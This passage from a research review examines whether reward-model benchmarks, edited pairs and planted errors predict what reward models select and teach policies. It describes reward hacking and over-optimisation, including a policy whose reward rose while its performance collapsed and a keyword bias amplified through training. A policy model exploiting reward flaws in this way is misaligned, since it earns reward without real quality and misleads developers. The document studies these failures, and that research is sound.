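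Some pairs differ in more than the intended feature. In a published example about research on clarifying questions, the vague reply is organised under labels such as "Data Utilization", while the specific reply is ordinary prose. The reward models chose the structured reply in 89.5% of the structure pairs, so layout could explain some of their apparent preference for vagueness. The double rewrite can't remove this confound if making a reply vaguer also adds the labels. The order of the rewrites could also bias the comparison, because the version with the stronger feature always came first and any gain from an extra round of polishing would have gone to the other version.

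Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for a link to natural data in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection. When only one reply in a pair was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. A reward model could learn from such imbalances to treat a feature as a sign of quality. On the edited pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

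This is evidence about where the preferences might come from, though a 54.4% imbalance is slight. It doesn't establish that the reward models rely on these features when they score natural responses. To show that, the researchers would have needed to measure how strongly the features correlate with the models' choices on ordinary pairs, preferably ones outside the training data. They compared edited and natural pairs only for the human labels. The correlations for length, sycophancy and vagueness were about the same in both, but the correlation for structure was clearly higher in the edited pairs and the one for jargon was lower. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people notice a feature more when it is the main difference between two replies.

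The researchers then fine-tuned the reward models on pairs in which the rejected reply had an added feature. The models' preference for vague replies fell by about 30 percentage points and their preference for jargon by about 26, while their average scores on RewardBench barely changed. Behaviour on edited pairs can therefore change a lot with little effect on a general benchmark. Perhaps these features seldom decide which reply wins on RewardBench, or gains on some items offset losses on others.

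### Adding a feature and taking it away

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain why a reward model scored one reply above another. Each explanation names a behaviour, such as answering the question before giving context. A second language model then adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring reply and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score.

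This guards against some unrequested changes. If the rewriter fixes typos whatever its instructions, the fix could raise the score of the reply with the added behaviour and make a useless explanation look correct. But it would also tend to raise the other reply's score, which should have fallen, so the explanation would fail.

With FsfairX as the reward model, about a quarter of the best explainer's proposals that passed when the behaviour was added failed when it was removed. Overall, 65.3% of its proposals passed the addition test, 58.6% passed the removal test, and 48.4% passed both. For GPT-4o without special training, 35.6% of proposals passed both.

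Even explanations that pass both tests can have very unequal effects. These examples come from two different reward models:

| Prompt | Behaviour | Change when added | Change when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Why can cattle fly?" | Answers directly before giving context | +2.73 | −1.31 |
| "Why are waves always on land?" | Asks which type of wave the user means | +2.47 | −0.31 |
| Solve 2v − 24 + 26 = 0 | Explains the solution step by step | +1.31 | −3.59 |

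In the first example, the rewriter added a plain "No" to a muddled reply that seemed to imply that cattle have wings, which improved the content as well as the order. In the second, the poor reply already ended with an irrelevant question about waves on the moon. The rewriter replaced it with a question about the type of wave, so part of the gain may come from removing the irrelevant question.

In the equation example, both replies were wrong. The correct answer is −1, but the higher-scoring reply reached 24 through a series of steps, and the lower-scoring one stated 4 without any. Removing the steps from the higher-scoring reply lowered its score by more than the original gap of 2.42. The edit plausibly explains why the reward model scored that reply higher, although the size of the effect would be a poor guide to other replies. RATE allows for this kind of asymmetry by estimating separate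 averages for replies that originally have an attribute and replies that originally lack it.

Fixed rules can also edit replies, in place of a language model. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) use such rules to neutralise surface features such as formatting, wordiness and stock phrases, though they acknowledge that the rules may sometimes remove useful content. They edit the preferred reply in each training pair and measure how much its lead over the rejected reply changes. They then give pairs with large changes less weight in training.

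Without correction, a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the RM-Bench benchmark was 69.0%. Accuracy rose to 73.1% when the researchers repeated these measurements throughout training. It fell to 66.4% when they measured only once before training, and to 67.7% when they measured only once soon after the start. A reward model's response to an edit can evidently change enough during training that a result for one saved copy is a poor guide to a later one.

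### Biases in newer reward models

*One Bias After Another* tests four recent reward models and an older one based on DeBERTa. To test for length bias, the researchers collected correct and incorrect answers to school maths problems, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively, and had a language model expand the correct ones to an average of 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct answer equally often whether or not it has been expanded, but none of the five did. The DeBERTa model favoured the long versions, while several newer models penalised them, sometimes enough to rank a short wrong answer above a long correct one. The researchers think that efforts to remove the old bias may have overcorrected it.

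Other biases persist. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The position of an answer in a list affected its score in all five models. The sycophancy test used only questions that a reward model had got right, and added a wrong suggestion to the user's message. The models favoured the wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time.

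The researchers found one further bias using unedited replies. They scored 4,800 replies to real users' prompts and measured how typical each reply was of the writing of each of ten language models. Every reward model favoured some language models' styles and penalised others'. The correlations between reward scores and typicality averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, though some reached 0.2 to 0.4.

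The paper also tests whether a correction learned from edited replies works on other data. The researchers average the final hidden states of the long correct answers and subtract the average for the short ones. They scale the difference to unit length to get a direction $p$ that roughly represents wordiness. Before the linear head computes a score, they remove the part of the hidden state $h$ that lies along $p$, leaving $h - (p \cdot h)\,p$.

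Removing the direction found in the maths answers also reduced the link between length and score on RewardBench 2, which covers many subjects. For the DeBERTa model, the correlation fell from 0.611 to 0.067. Average accuracy across the five models fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The drop in correlation is some of the best evidence that an edited pair can reveal something about ordinary replies, because removing a mere quirk of the edited text should not have had such a large effect on a different dataset.

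The direction of an effect in a probe does not always match the direction of the correlation on a benchmark. The Llama-based Skywork model, one of the newer models, penalised wordy maths answers, yet its scores on RewardBench 2 correlated positively with length (0.267, or 0.305 after the correction). The two findings are compatible, because longer replies on the benchmark may be better in other ways. But predicting from the maths result that the model would give lower scores to longer replies would have been wrong for the benchmark as a whole.

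The researchers also tested sets of 64 candidate replies to the same prompt. On open-ended prompts, the average absolute correlation between length and reward fell from 0.10 to 0.04 after the correction. Length was only weakly related to the ranking even before the correction, despite its clear effects in the edited pairs. The researchers computed a new direction from open-ended replies for this test, so this result doesn't show that the maths direction would have worked as well. On new maths problems, the correlation fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

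For sycophancy, removing a direction for agreement with the user could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without other drawbacks, such as less agreement with correct ones. The paper does not examine how any of these biases affect a policy trained on the reward.

### Natural errors and induced errors

Planted errors test whether a reward model notices a fault. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared them directly with errors that language models make on their own. In the benchmark's factuality section, a reward model scores four replies to a real user's question and has to give the only accurate one the highest score. Some of the inaccurate replies came from language models that were trying to answer the question, and others came from models told to include subtle factual errors.

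Malik and colleagues built versions of the test with only natural errors, only induced errors, or both. The version with only natural errors was the hardest for reward models. They infer that reward models are good at spotting induced errors. They used a mixture in the final benchmark because natural errors alone would have left too few questions.

They do not test why natural errors are harder, but one plausible reason is that a language model told to make an error may produce a conspicuous one, such as the "bat-smacking bonus" in Test cricket that one inaccurate reply in the benchmark describes. A natural error is more likely to reflect something false the model has learned, and a reward model built from a similar base model may have learned it too. Whatever the reason, a reward model's success rate on induced errors will probably overstate its success on natural ones.

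Malik and colleagues also report a correlation above 0.85, probably between reward models' scores when the four replies are drawn at random from many language models and their scores when all four come from the same one. The correlation is reported just after those two methods are compared, but the wording is ambiguous and the paper gives no table of the figures. It would therefore be unsafe to cite it as proof that reward models rank the same on induced errors as on natural ones.

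Such a correlation could exist even if induced errors were much easier to catch than natural ones. Suppose three reward models catch 50%, 60% and 70% of natural errors, and 75%, 80% and 85% of induced ones. The correlation is perfect and the ranking is identical, but the induced test overstates the weakest model's success by 25 points. A developer could rely on the induced test to choose among the three models, but not to estimate how many false statements the chosen model would miss.

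Two tests can be equally hard on average and still rank reward models in opposite orders. When a comparison includes both very good and very bad models, the correlation can be above 0.85 even if the order of the best few is unreliable, and a developer is likely to be choosing between those few.

### Where the error is

Detection may also depend on where an error occurs. In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 answer 100 prompts at eight lengths, from about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They inserted a false statement or a harmful passage into each rejected reply, and a similar but true or harmless passage at the same point in the preferred reply. Both replies are therefore interrupted, and only the content of the interruption differs. RATE's double rewrite similarly gives both versions the same disturbance.

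There was one insertion for every 1,000 tokens, and the test has 7,200 pairs in all. That total matches what a separate pair for each insertion would give, with one false or harmful passage in each pair.

Huang and colleagues ran the test on an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model with a linear head and on GPT-4o, which judges replies by writing a verdict and so is not a reward model in the sense used here. The Skywork model's accuracy depended little on the length of the reply but was higher when the error came near the end. GPT-4o became less accurate as replies grew longer, and it missed more errors in the middle than at either end.

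Huang and colleagues suggest that training causes the pattern in the Skywork model, because the two sequences in a training pair begin with the same prompt and differ only later. The cause could also be that the head reads the last token's hidden state, which may carry more information about recent text. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, and results from one reward model are not enough to show that the pattern is general.

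If other reward models behave similarly, a test with all its errors in the closing paragraph would overstate their reliability on replies that go wrong early. Inserted errors also differ from natural ones because a writer who believes a false statement tends to build on it, while the text around an inserted error was written without it and may contradict it. Huang and colleagues left mathematical reasoning out of the test because an inserted error would disrupt the logic of the steps that follow.

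## Do probe and benchmark results predict what a reward model selects and teaches?

Benchmarks, edited pairs and planted errors test a reward model on responses that a researcher chose, but in use it scores whatever the policy writes. Its ranking of these on-policy responses determines which one a user gets from best-of-n sampling and what the policy learns in reinforcement learning.

### Accuracy depends on whose replies it covers

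In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin and colleagues measured the same reward models on two sets of replies to the same prompts. The on-policy replies came from the model they were about to train, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and the others came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. To have a known right answer for every pair, they used another reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judges. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences and varied how many of the training prompts came with on-policy pairs.

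| Training prompts with on-policy pairs | Accuracy on the policy's replies | Accuracy on UltraFeedback replies | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |

The two accuracies rank the models in nearly opposite orders. A developer who went by the UltraFeedback figures would choose the model in the last row, which is the least accurate on the replies it would have to score. Razin and colleagues found that models with high accuracy on the dataset and low accuracy on the policy's replies trained policies poorly and tended to cause over-optimisation.

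All of these were complete replies to ordinary prompts. If accuracy can change this much between two sets of natural responses, we need direct evidence before using a ranking of single tokens to predict results on either set.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

The last column of the table shows how far apart a reward model places the replies that a policy is likely to write. For a prompt $x$ and two replies $y$ and $y'$ sampled independently from the policy, the reward variance is

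$$\text{Var} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big].$$

Low reward variance slows reinforcement learning. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer.

Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100, so the researchers first put all their reward models on a common scale. The variance must also be measured on the policy's replies. Christian and colleagues found that public reward models differ greatly in how widely they spread their single-token scores, but a model with a wide spread on single tokens can still give a policy's replies almost identical scores.

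To separate the effect of variance from that of accuracy, Razin and colleagues made a sixth reward model by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. It ranked every pair correctly, but its variance was only 0.111, and the policy trained on it improved much more slowly than policies trained on the less accurate models. Across the six models, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass through the training prompts. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's replies and −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

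The negative correlations may not generalize, because the squeezed model was built to be accurate and slow. Among the other five models, on-policy accuracy and variance fall together from row to row, so we can't tell which of the two made some of them better for training.

Variance also depends on the policy, because a reward model may separate one policy's replies but barely separate another's. Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, including the two GRM models that had ranked "love" and "freedom" first in the single-token study. The best reward model differed from policy to policy. The least accurate of the four had the highest score variance for every policy, and training with it raised its own score the most, but the true reward did not rise to match. Any fixed ranking of reward models, whether from tokens or a benchmark, will therefore be wrong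 for some policies.

### A benchmark that predicts selection better than training

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well reward models perform in practice. For best-of-n sampling, they generated 16 replies per prompt with Tulu 3 8B SFT, an instruction-tuned model. They had each of 113 reward models pick the reply it scored highest, then graded the picks on seven tasks, including maths, coding and factual questions. A reward model's average benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the average grade of its picks. The benchmark's factuality section was the best single predictor, and its maths section predicted maths and coding results especially well.

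This is the best evidence so far that a fixed test can predict what a reward model selects. The test uses full replies, mostly to real users' prompts. However, the 113 reward models are not fully independent, because the team trained many of them from a few base models and datasets.

Benchmark scores predicted results much less well for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used the PPO algorithm to train the same policy with 17 reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training, and a version trained on the same preference data without a reward model averaged 60.3. Reward models with low benchmark scores produced weaker policies, but those that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark all produced policies that averaged close to 60.3.

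That pattern held only when the reward model and the policy started from the same model. Results dropped sharply when the reward model was built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, even though these two models share a pretrained ancestor and differ only in later training. In this setup, reward models near the top of the benchmark often failed to improve the policy. Results also dropped when the reward model was trained on prompts unlike those used in reinforcement learning, though the base model had a stronger effect. Changing the penalty for drifting from the starting policy did not eliminate the drop, and other benchmarks failed in the same way.

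Malik and colleagues needed the policy and reward model to share a tokenizer, so they did not try more distant pairings such as Llama with Gemma. Christian and colleagues had found that base models influence single-token scores. Neither team tested whether that influence also explains Malik and colleagues' results, though it may. A reward model could rank tokens very differently from its policy's relatives and still train the policy well, or the reverse.

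### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied generative reward models, which are language models that compare two replies in writing and then name the better one. Researchers can therefore check the reasoning as well as the verdict. Although these models return a verdict instead of a score, developers test and use them in much the same way as other reward models.

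Two of these models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, had accuracies within a point of each other on three benchmarks. Lai and colleagues used each one to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B the policy kept improving, but with RRM-32B its average score on general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks collapsed.

Lai and colleagues then had Google's Gemini 3 Pro compare the written reasons behind each correct verdict with a reference explanation. In their example, a user is upset about a presentation that went badly, and the better reply offers comfort. A model may reach the correct verdict because that reply has a bulleted list, and a policy trained on such verdicts can earn reward by adding lists. On one benchmark, the reasons did not match the reference for 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts, against 40.0% for Qwen3-14B.

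Ordinary accuracy on three benchmarks correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the trained policy, across the generative reward models used for training. A stricter score, which counts a verdict only if the reasons also match, correlated at 0.92 to 0.96.

Much of that contrast comes from one model, RRM-32B, which had fairly good accuracy but a very poor policy score. Among the other six models whose policy scores the paper lists, the correlation with those scores is 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score. The stricter score still predicts better, but six models are too few to establish by how much, and the researchers had trained two of the six to do well on it. Gemini also wrote many of the reference explanations it later used for grading.

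An ordinary reward model gives no reasons, so this check isn't available for it. Edited pairs are the nearest substitute.

### Six reward models are too few

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models recognise a reply that suits a particular user. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one reply that met the user's specific wishes and another that deliberately avoided them. People rated both kinds highly for accuracy and relevance, so the pairs are more like edited replies than two ordinary samples from a policy.

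The researchers then used six reward models for best-of-16 selection and for PPO, with a small policy of 0.5 billion parameters. They compared rankings with Spearman's correlation, which, like Kendall's tau, runs from −1 to 1. The benchmark ranking had a correlation of 0.26 with the best-of-16 ranking and 0.37 with the PPO ranking. Ma and colleagues describe the link as strong, and these correlations were higher than those of two earlier personalised benchmarks, which ranged from 0.03 to 0.14. But two unrelated rankings of six items would produce a correlation beyond ±0.37 about half the time. The paper's narrow confidence intervals show that each model's accuracy is well measured, but they don't measure how much the correlation would change with six different models.

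The smallest InternLM2 reward model had the lowest benchmark accuracy of the six in all three subject areas, between 48.5% and 59.0%, yet it produced the second-best policy in both best-of-16 selection and PPO training. The best-of-16 and PPO rankings were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.94. In this small sample, best-of-16 results predicted PPO results far better than benchmark accuracy did.

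### Effects that cancel before they reach the policy

A probe can find a real effect on a reward model's scores that has no influence on any policy. For example, adding the same amount to the score of every reply to a prompt doesn't change which reply best-of-n selects. The added amount also cancels in GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that rewards each reply according to how far it scores above or below the average of a group of replies to the same prompt.

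In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how much of one demographic effect cancels. They built pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they describe someone as Black or white, or as female or male, using requests that should get the same answer either way, such as cooking instructions. A policy wrote 16 replies to each prompt, and a Skywork reward model scored each reply under both versions of the prompt. The researchers kept only replies that contained none of the demographic words on their list, so the reply text was identical in both cases.

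The same reply scored 0.24 points higher on average under the white or male prompt, but the gap depended on which prompt the policy had been answering. Replies written for the white prompt scored 0.331 points higher under it than under the Black prompt, while replies written for the Black prompt scored only 0.153 points higher under the white one. Without this breakdown, the average gap looks like a bias that training would pass on.

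These two figures separate the effect into a constant $c$, which favours the white prompt whatever the reply, and a bonus $b$ for a reply that matches its own prompt:

$$c + b = 0.331, \qquad c - b = 0.153.$$

So the constant $c$ is about 0.24 and the bonus $b$ is about 0.09. For gender, the two gaps were 0.379 and 0.088, which gives a $c$ of about 0.23 and a $b$ of about 0.15.

The constant cancels, but the bonus can affect training because replies to the same prompt differ in how closely they fit the person described. The reward model scores the closer fit higher even when no demographic word appears, so GRPO teaches the policy to tailor its answers. Demir and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy this way, after preparing it on text with no references to people. Before GRPO, replies written for the two groups scored almost the same when the reward model scored them under the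 same prompt. After training, the replies written for the group named in the prompt scored clearly higher.

Three language models also rated the trained policy's replies. They found more differences in advice and tone, and more unrequested comments about race or gender, than before training. Their individual ratings were noisy, with only fair agreement after correcting for chance, but the replies scored worse than before on all four qualities rated.

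The same design could show how much of the gap in Yang's dialect study was only a constant.

### One keyword, from probe to policy

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) followed a single bias through every stage from the preference data to the trained policy. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy to answer prompts containing "can you" with either a helpful response that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that did not.

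The policy then wrote four replies to each of 5,120 prompts, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers paired the best reply with the worst. In 41.2% of the pairs, only the preferred reply contained "AI", and in 0.12% only the rejected reply did. But when two replies had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time. Replies containing the word ranked higher because they were better answers. A survey of human raters gave a similar result.

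The labels on these pairs don't show whether people liked the help or the keyword. To find out what a reward model trained on them had learned, Hahm and colleagues wrote 1,000 new pairs with similar content, in which only one reply mentioned "AI". The reward model scored the reply with the keyword higher in 76.9% of pairs, by an average of 0.61 points.

The table shows the share of replies containing "AI" before and after each use of a reward model trained on pairs from a keyword policy.

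| Policy | Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword policy | Best-of-16 | 20% | 60% |
| Keyword policy | PPO | 19% | 100% |
| Keyword policy with a weaker link to quality | Best-of-16 | 11.0% | 33.2% |
| Ordinary Qwen3-4B policy | PPO | 10.0% | 21.4% |
| Ordinary Llama-3.2-3B policy | PPO | 11.0% | 15.0% |

The probe correctly predicted the direction of the effect in the first two rows, but it could not have predicted its size. Training on the same kind of biased data raised the use of "AI" by about 80 percentage points in the keyword policy, but by only 4 and 11 points in the two ordinary policies, which had no built-in link between the keyword and quality. Those two rows use newly trained reward models and report the checkpoint with the best replies, so the comparison is approximate.

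Hahm and colleagues repeated the best-of-n test with four public reward models that had not been trained on the biased data. On the edited pairs, all four gave the reply without the keyword a higher score. But when they selected among the keyword policy's own replies, the share of selected replies containing "AI" rose with the number of samples. The better replies contained the keyword, so selecting for quality also selected for the keyword, even though the keyword itself slightly lowered the score.

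Here a well-made edited pair predicted the wrong direction. It correctly measured the effect of the keyword by itself, but the outcome depended on what came with the keyword in the policy's replies. When the researchers made replies with and without the keyword about equally good, selection no longer increased the keyword's use. RATE's results suggest the same thing can happen with length.

The policy in these experiments is artificial, and Hahm and colleagues don't establish whether such a link arises in normal training. A small amount of biased data may be enough, though. In one test, best-of-n amplified the keyword about as strongly when only 5% of the reward model's training pairs favoured it and the rest came from an ordinary dataset.

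### How optimisation changes the replies

A test on the policy's current replies can also go out of date, because training changes what the policy writes. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and optimised policies against the smaller ones. As training continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

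They found that simple formulas fit the large model's score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, the formulas are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that differ between the two methods. Suppose that for best-of-n $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25. True quality then peaks at $d = 2$, a KL divergence of 4, which takes about 150 samples per prompt. By $d = 4$ the whole gain has gone. Larger reward models and more preference data delayed the decline.

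Later experiments show the same thing happening with newer models, including RRM-32B, where reward rose while the policy collapsed. Razin and colleagues found that true reward levelled off sooner, and sometimes fell, when they continued training with an imperfect reward model. When Ma and colleagues ran PPO with no penalty for drifting from the starting model, two of their six policies ended up worse on average than that model. All six reward models improved on the starting model with best-of-16, which can only choose among replies that the model already writes.

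Correcting one bias can create another problem. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with a Skywork reward model and subtracted points for length. At the lower of two penalty settings, a 300-token reply lost 12 points. The replies became shorter, as intended, but also more confident in tone, and the policy's accuracy fell on trivia questions that it had to answer in its own words. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so that test alone would not have revealed the drop. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels.

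Lamparth and colleagues prove that sometimes no score computed on a fixed set of replies can detect this kind of failure. A correction that works, one that shifts the bias to another feature and one that goes too far can all give identical results on the test set, even if the researcher knows the true quality of every reply in it. They differ in how the policy behaves after training. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published corrections for such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to tell these outcomes apart.

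Optimisation can also move a policy towards text that its starting version would almost never write, so scores on strange inputs, such as Zhang and colleagues' high-scoring gibberish, may still matter. How well the penalty for drifting from that version protects against this depends on how common extreme reward errors are.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an analysis that depends on whether errors are heavy-tailed or light-tailed. Errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of a large value falls more slowly than exponentially, and light-tailed if it falls at least exponentially. If training raises the policy's chance of writing a reply with reward above some threshold $t$ from one in a trillion to one in a thousand, the KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.02, because the policy behaves as before 99.9% of the time.

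The policy's gain depends on the tail of the reward distribution. If the chance of a reward above $t$ is $1/t^2$ (heavy-tailed), one-in-a-trillion replies have rewards above a million, and the average reward rises by at least 1,000. If the chance is $e^{-t}$ (light-tailed), those replies have rewards above about 28, and the average rises by about 0.03. With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can therefore reach an unlimited average reward with almost no increase in KL divergence and be no more useful than before. With light-tailed errors that are independent of true quality, the paper proves that relaxing the KL penalty leads to better replies.

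Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models' scores have light or heavy tails by scoring random token strings and examining how quickly the highest scores thinned out. They also adapted a search algorithm to look for high-scoring strings. The results were consistent with light tails, which is mildly reassuring.

Random strings are more suitable here than for testing how a reward model ranks ordinary answers, because the aim is to learn about extreme errors. They are still a substitute for replies from the starting policy, whose distribution the theorem uses. Random sampling can also miss the extremes, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' test. The independence assumption may also fail, because error and reply quality rose together in the keyword experiments.

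## How have isolated test inputs fared in language processing, toxicity scoring and vision research?

Researchers used simple test inputs to predict behaviour on ordinary inputs long before anyone scored single tokens with a reward model, and in a few fields they checked the predictions. The systems are mostly old and none is a reward model, but the checks give some idea of when such predictions work and why they fail.

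### Word lists and working systems

Many older language systems began by looking up each word's embedding, a fixed list of numbers learned from the words that tend to appear near it. Researchers often tested embeddings for bias with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which uses lists of isolated words. To compare a set of career words $A$ with a set of family words $B$, it gives each word $w$ the association

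$$s(w) = \text{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w,a) - \text{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w,b),$$

where the cosine is close to 1 if two embeddings point in nearly the same direction. Suppose "he" averages 0.50 with the career words and 0.30 with the family words, while "she" averages 0.35 and 0.45. Their associations are 0.20 and −0.10, so "he" is more closely tied to careers. WEAT adds up the associations for a list of male words, subtracts the total for a list of female words, and scales the result by a standard deviation.

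Researchers came to treat a lower WEAT score as a sign of a fairer system. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested that assumption in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They trained English and Spanish embeddings with word2vec and fastText, and raised or lowered the bias by removing sentences from the training text or by moving word vectors closer together or further apart after training. They used each embedding in a system that detected hate speech or worked out whom a pronoun refers to, and measured how much the system's errors differed between groups. Across hundreds of trained models, no correlation between WEAT and the system's bias held in all conditions.

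For English hate speech, WEAT correlated positively with the gap in detection rates when the researchers had adjusted the finished embeddings, but negatively when they had adjusted the training text, so the two trends cancelled out in the pooled data.

The main exception was pronoun resolution with word2vec, where the correlation was moderate and positive. The pronoun test uses sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because she was overwhelmed with clients" and, like WEAT, relies on common career words. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had expected the clearest relationship here because the two tests match so closely.

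Later work partly supports that explanation. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT words taken from the application tests. The correlations were then moderate to high for pronoun resolution but remained weak or absent for hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined a different internal measure of gender bias. That measure had correlated strongly with bias in applications when both came from the same dataset, but the correlation nearly vanished ($r^2 = 0.025$) when the internal measure came from another dataset.

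Matching the test words to the application therefore seems to help, but it isn't enough. It also helps more with predicting how embeddings rank than with predicting how large each one's gap is. In the 2024 analysis, even an embedding with a WEAT score of zero had a gap of about 0.1 in F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, on the pronoun test. For reward models, this suggests taking probe words from the replies of interest and scoring them under the prompts that produced those replies.

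One reason for WEAT's failures applies less to reward models. WEAT tests only word embeddings, and the system built on them learns further weights that can amplify a bias or remove its effect. A reward model uses the same complete set of weights to score single tokens and natural responses. This advantage disappears when predicting how a trained policy will behave, because that behaviour also depends on reinforcement learning.

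### Short questions and long stories

*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared short tests of gender bias with more realistic writing tasks, using seven language models that are all now several generations old. The short tests measured how strongly each model linked 40 occupations with men or women, using pronoun questions and the next word after fragments such as "accountant is". The realistic tasks were bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a given job, profiles of imaginary users, and reading exercises for people learning English. Each of the three Llama 2 models wrote 30 texts per occupation for each task, and the researchers counted the pronouns.

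They applied the same three measures to short and long texts:

- *Stereotype* is how much more often the model follows the usual gender of an occupation than goes against it.
- *Neutrality* is the average distance from an even split between men and women, so 0 is best.
- *Skew* is the overall lean towards men.

A model that made every nurse a woman and every carpenter a man could have no overall gender skew, even though each occupation would be as far as possible from an even split.

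The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model was the least biased of the three Llama 2 models on the short tests by all three measures. On realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, while a model picked at random would average three. The four Flan-PaLM models showed a similar pattern. Choosing a model by the short tests would not have helped a developer here, though nine overlapping comparisons are too few to rule out a modest relationship.

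The realistic tasks also gave conflicting results. If stories and user profiles rank the models differently, no short test that produces a single ranking can predict both. The same problem arises for reward models, since Razin and colleagues found nearly opposite accuracy rankings on two sets of ordinary replies. A probe might predict a reward model's choices among legal answers but fail on recipes, so any claim about its predictive validity has to specify the kind of response.

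*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reviews the bias literature and similarly concludes that different tests of a model's associations can disagree, and that their scores can change without a change in the model's behaviour.

### Toxicity scores for templates and real comments

Toxicity classifiers are a closer parallel to reward models, because both take a text and return one number. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) studied classifiers trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. Since roughly a tenth of all comments were toxic, more than half of those containing "gay" must have been toxic.

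To measure the problem, the researchers made 77,000 test sentences by putting 51 identity terms into templates, some harmless ("I am a ___ person, ask me anything") and some toxic ("I hate all ___"). They then added to the training data 4,620 harmless Wikipedia passages, chosen to balance the terms that appeared too often in toxic comments. This reduced the variation in false alarms between terms by 29%. Adding the same number of random passages increased it by 5%, so the improvement came from the choice of passages rather than the extra data. Performance on ordinary comments hardly changed, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues' fine-tuning hardly changed reward models' benchmark scores.

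Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, checked the templates against reality. They collected 1.8 million real comments, had people rate all of them for toxicity, and had people record which groups 450,000 of them mentioned. They tested two versions of the public classifier Perspective, the later of which used Dixon and colleagues' correction. One of their measures is the probability that a harmless text mentioning a group scores lower than a toxic text from the rest of the data. A perfect classifier gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5. These are some of the results on the templates:

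| Term in the template | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| black | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Borkan and colleagues report that the terms with the worst results on templates match the groups with the worst results on real comments, which is one of the better outcomes for an artificial test in these fields. The match is clearest for gay and lesbian people. It is looser for Black and Jewish people, who were also among the groups most affected in real comments, because templates containing "black" had almost perfect scores on the measure used and "jewish" was not among the 20 worst terms. Real comments also revealed more bias overall than the templates did.

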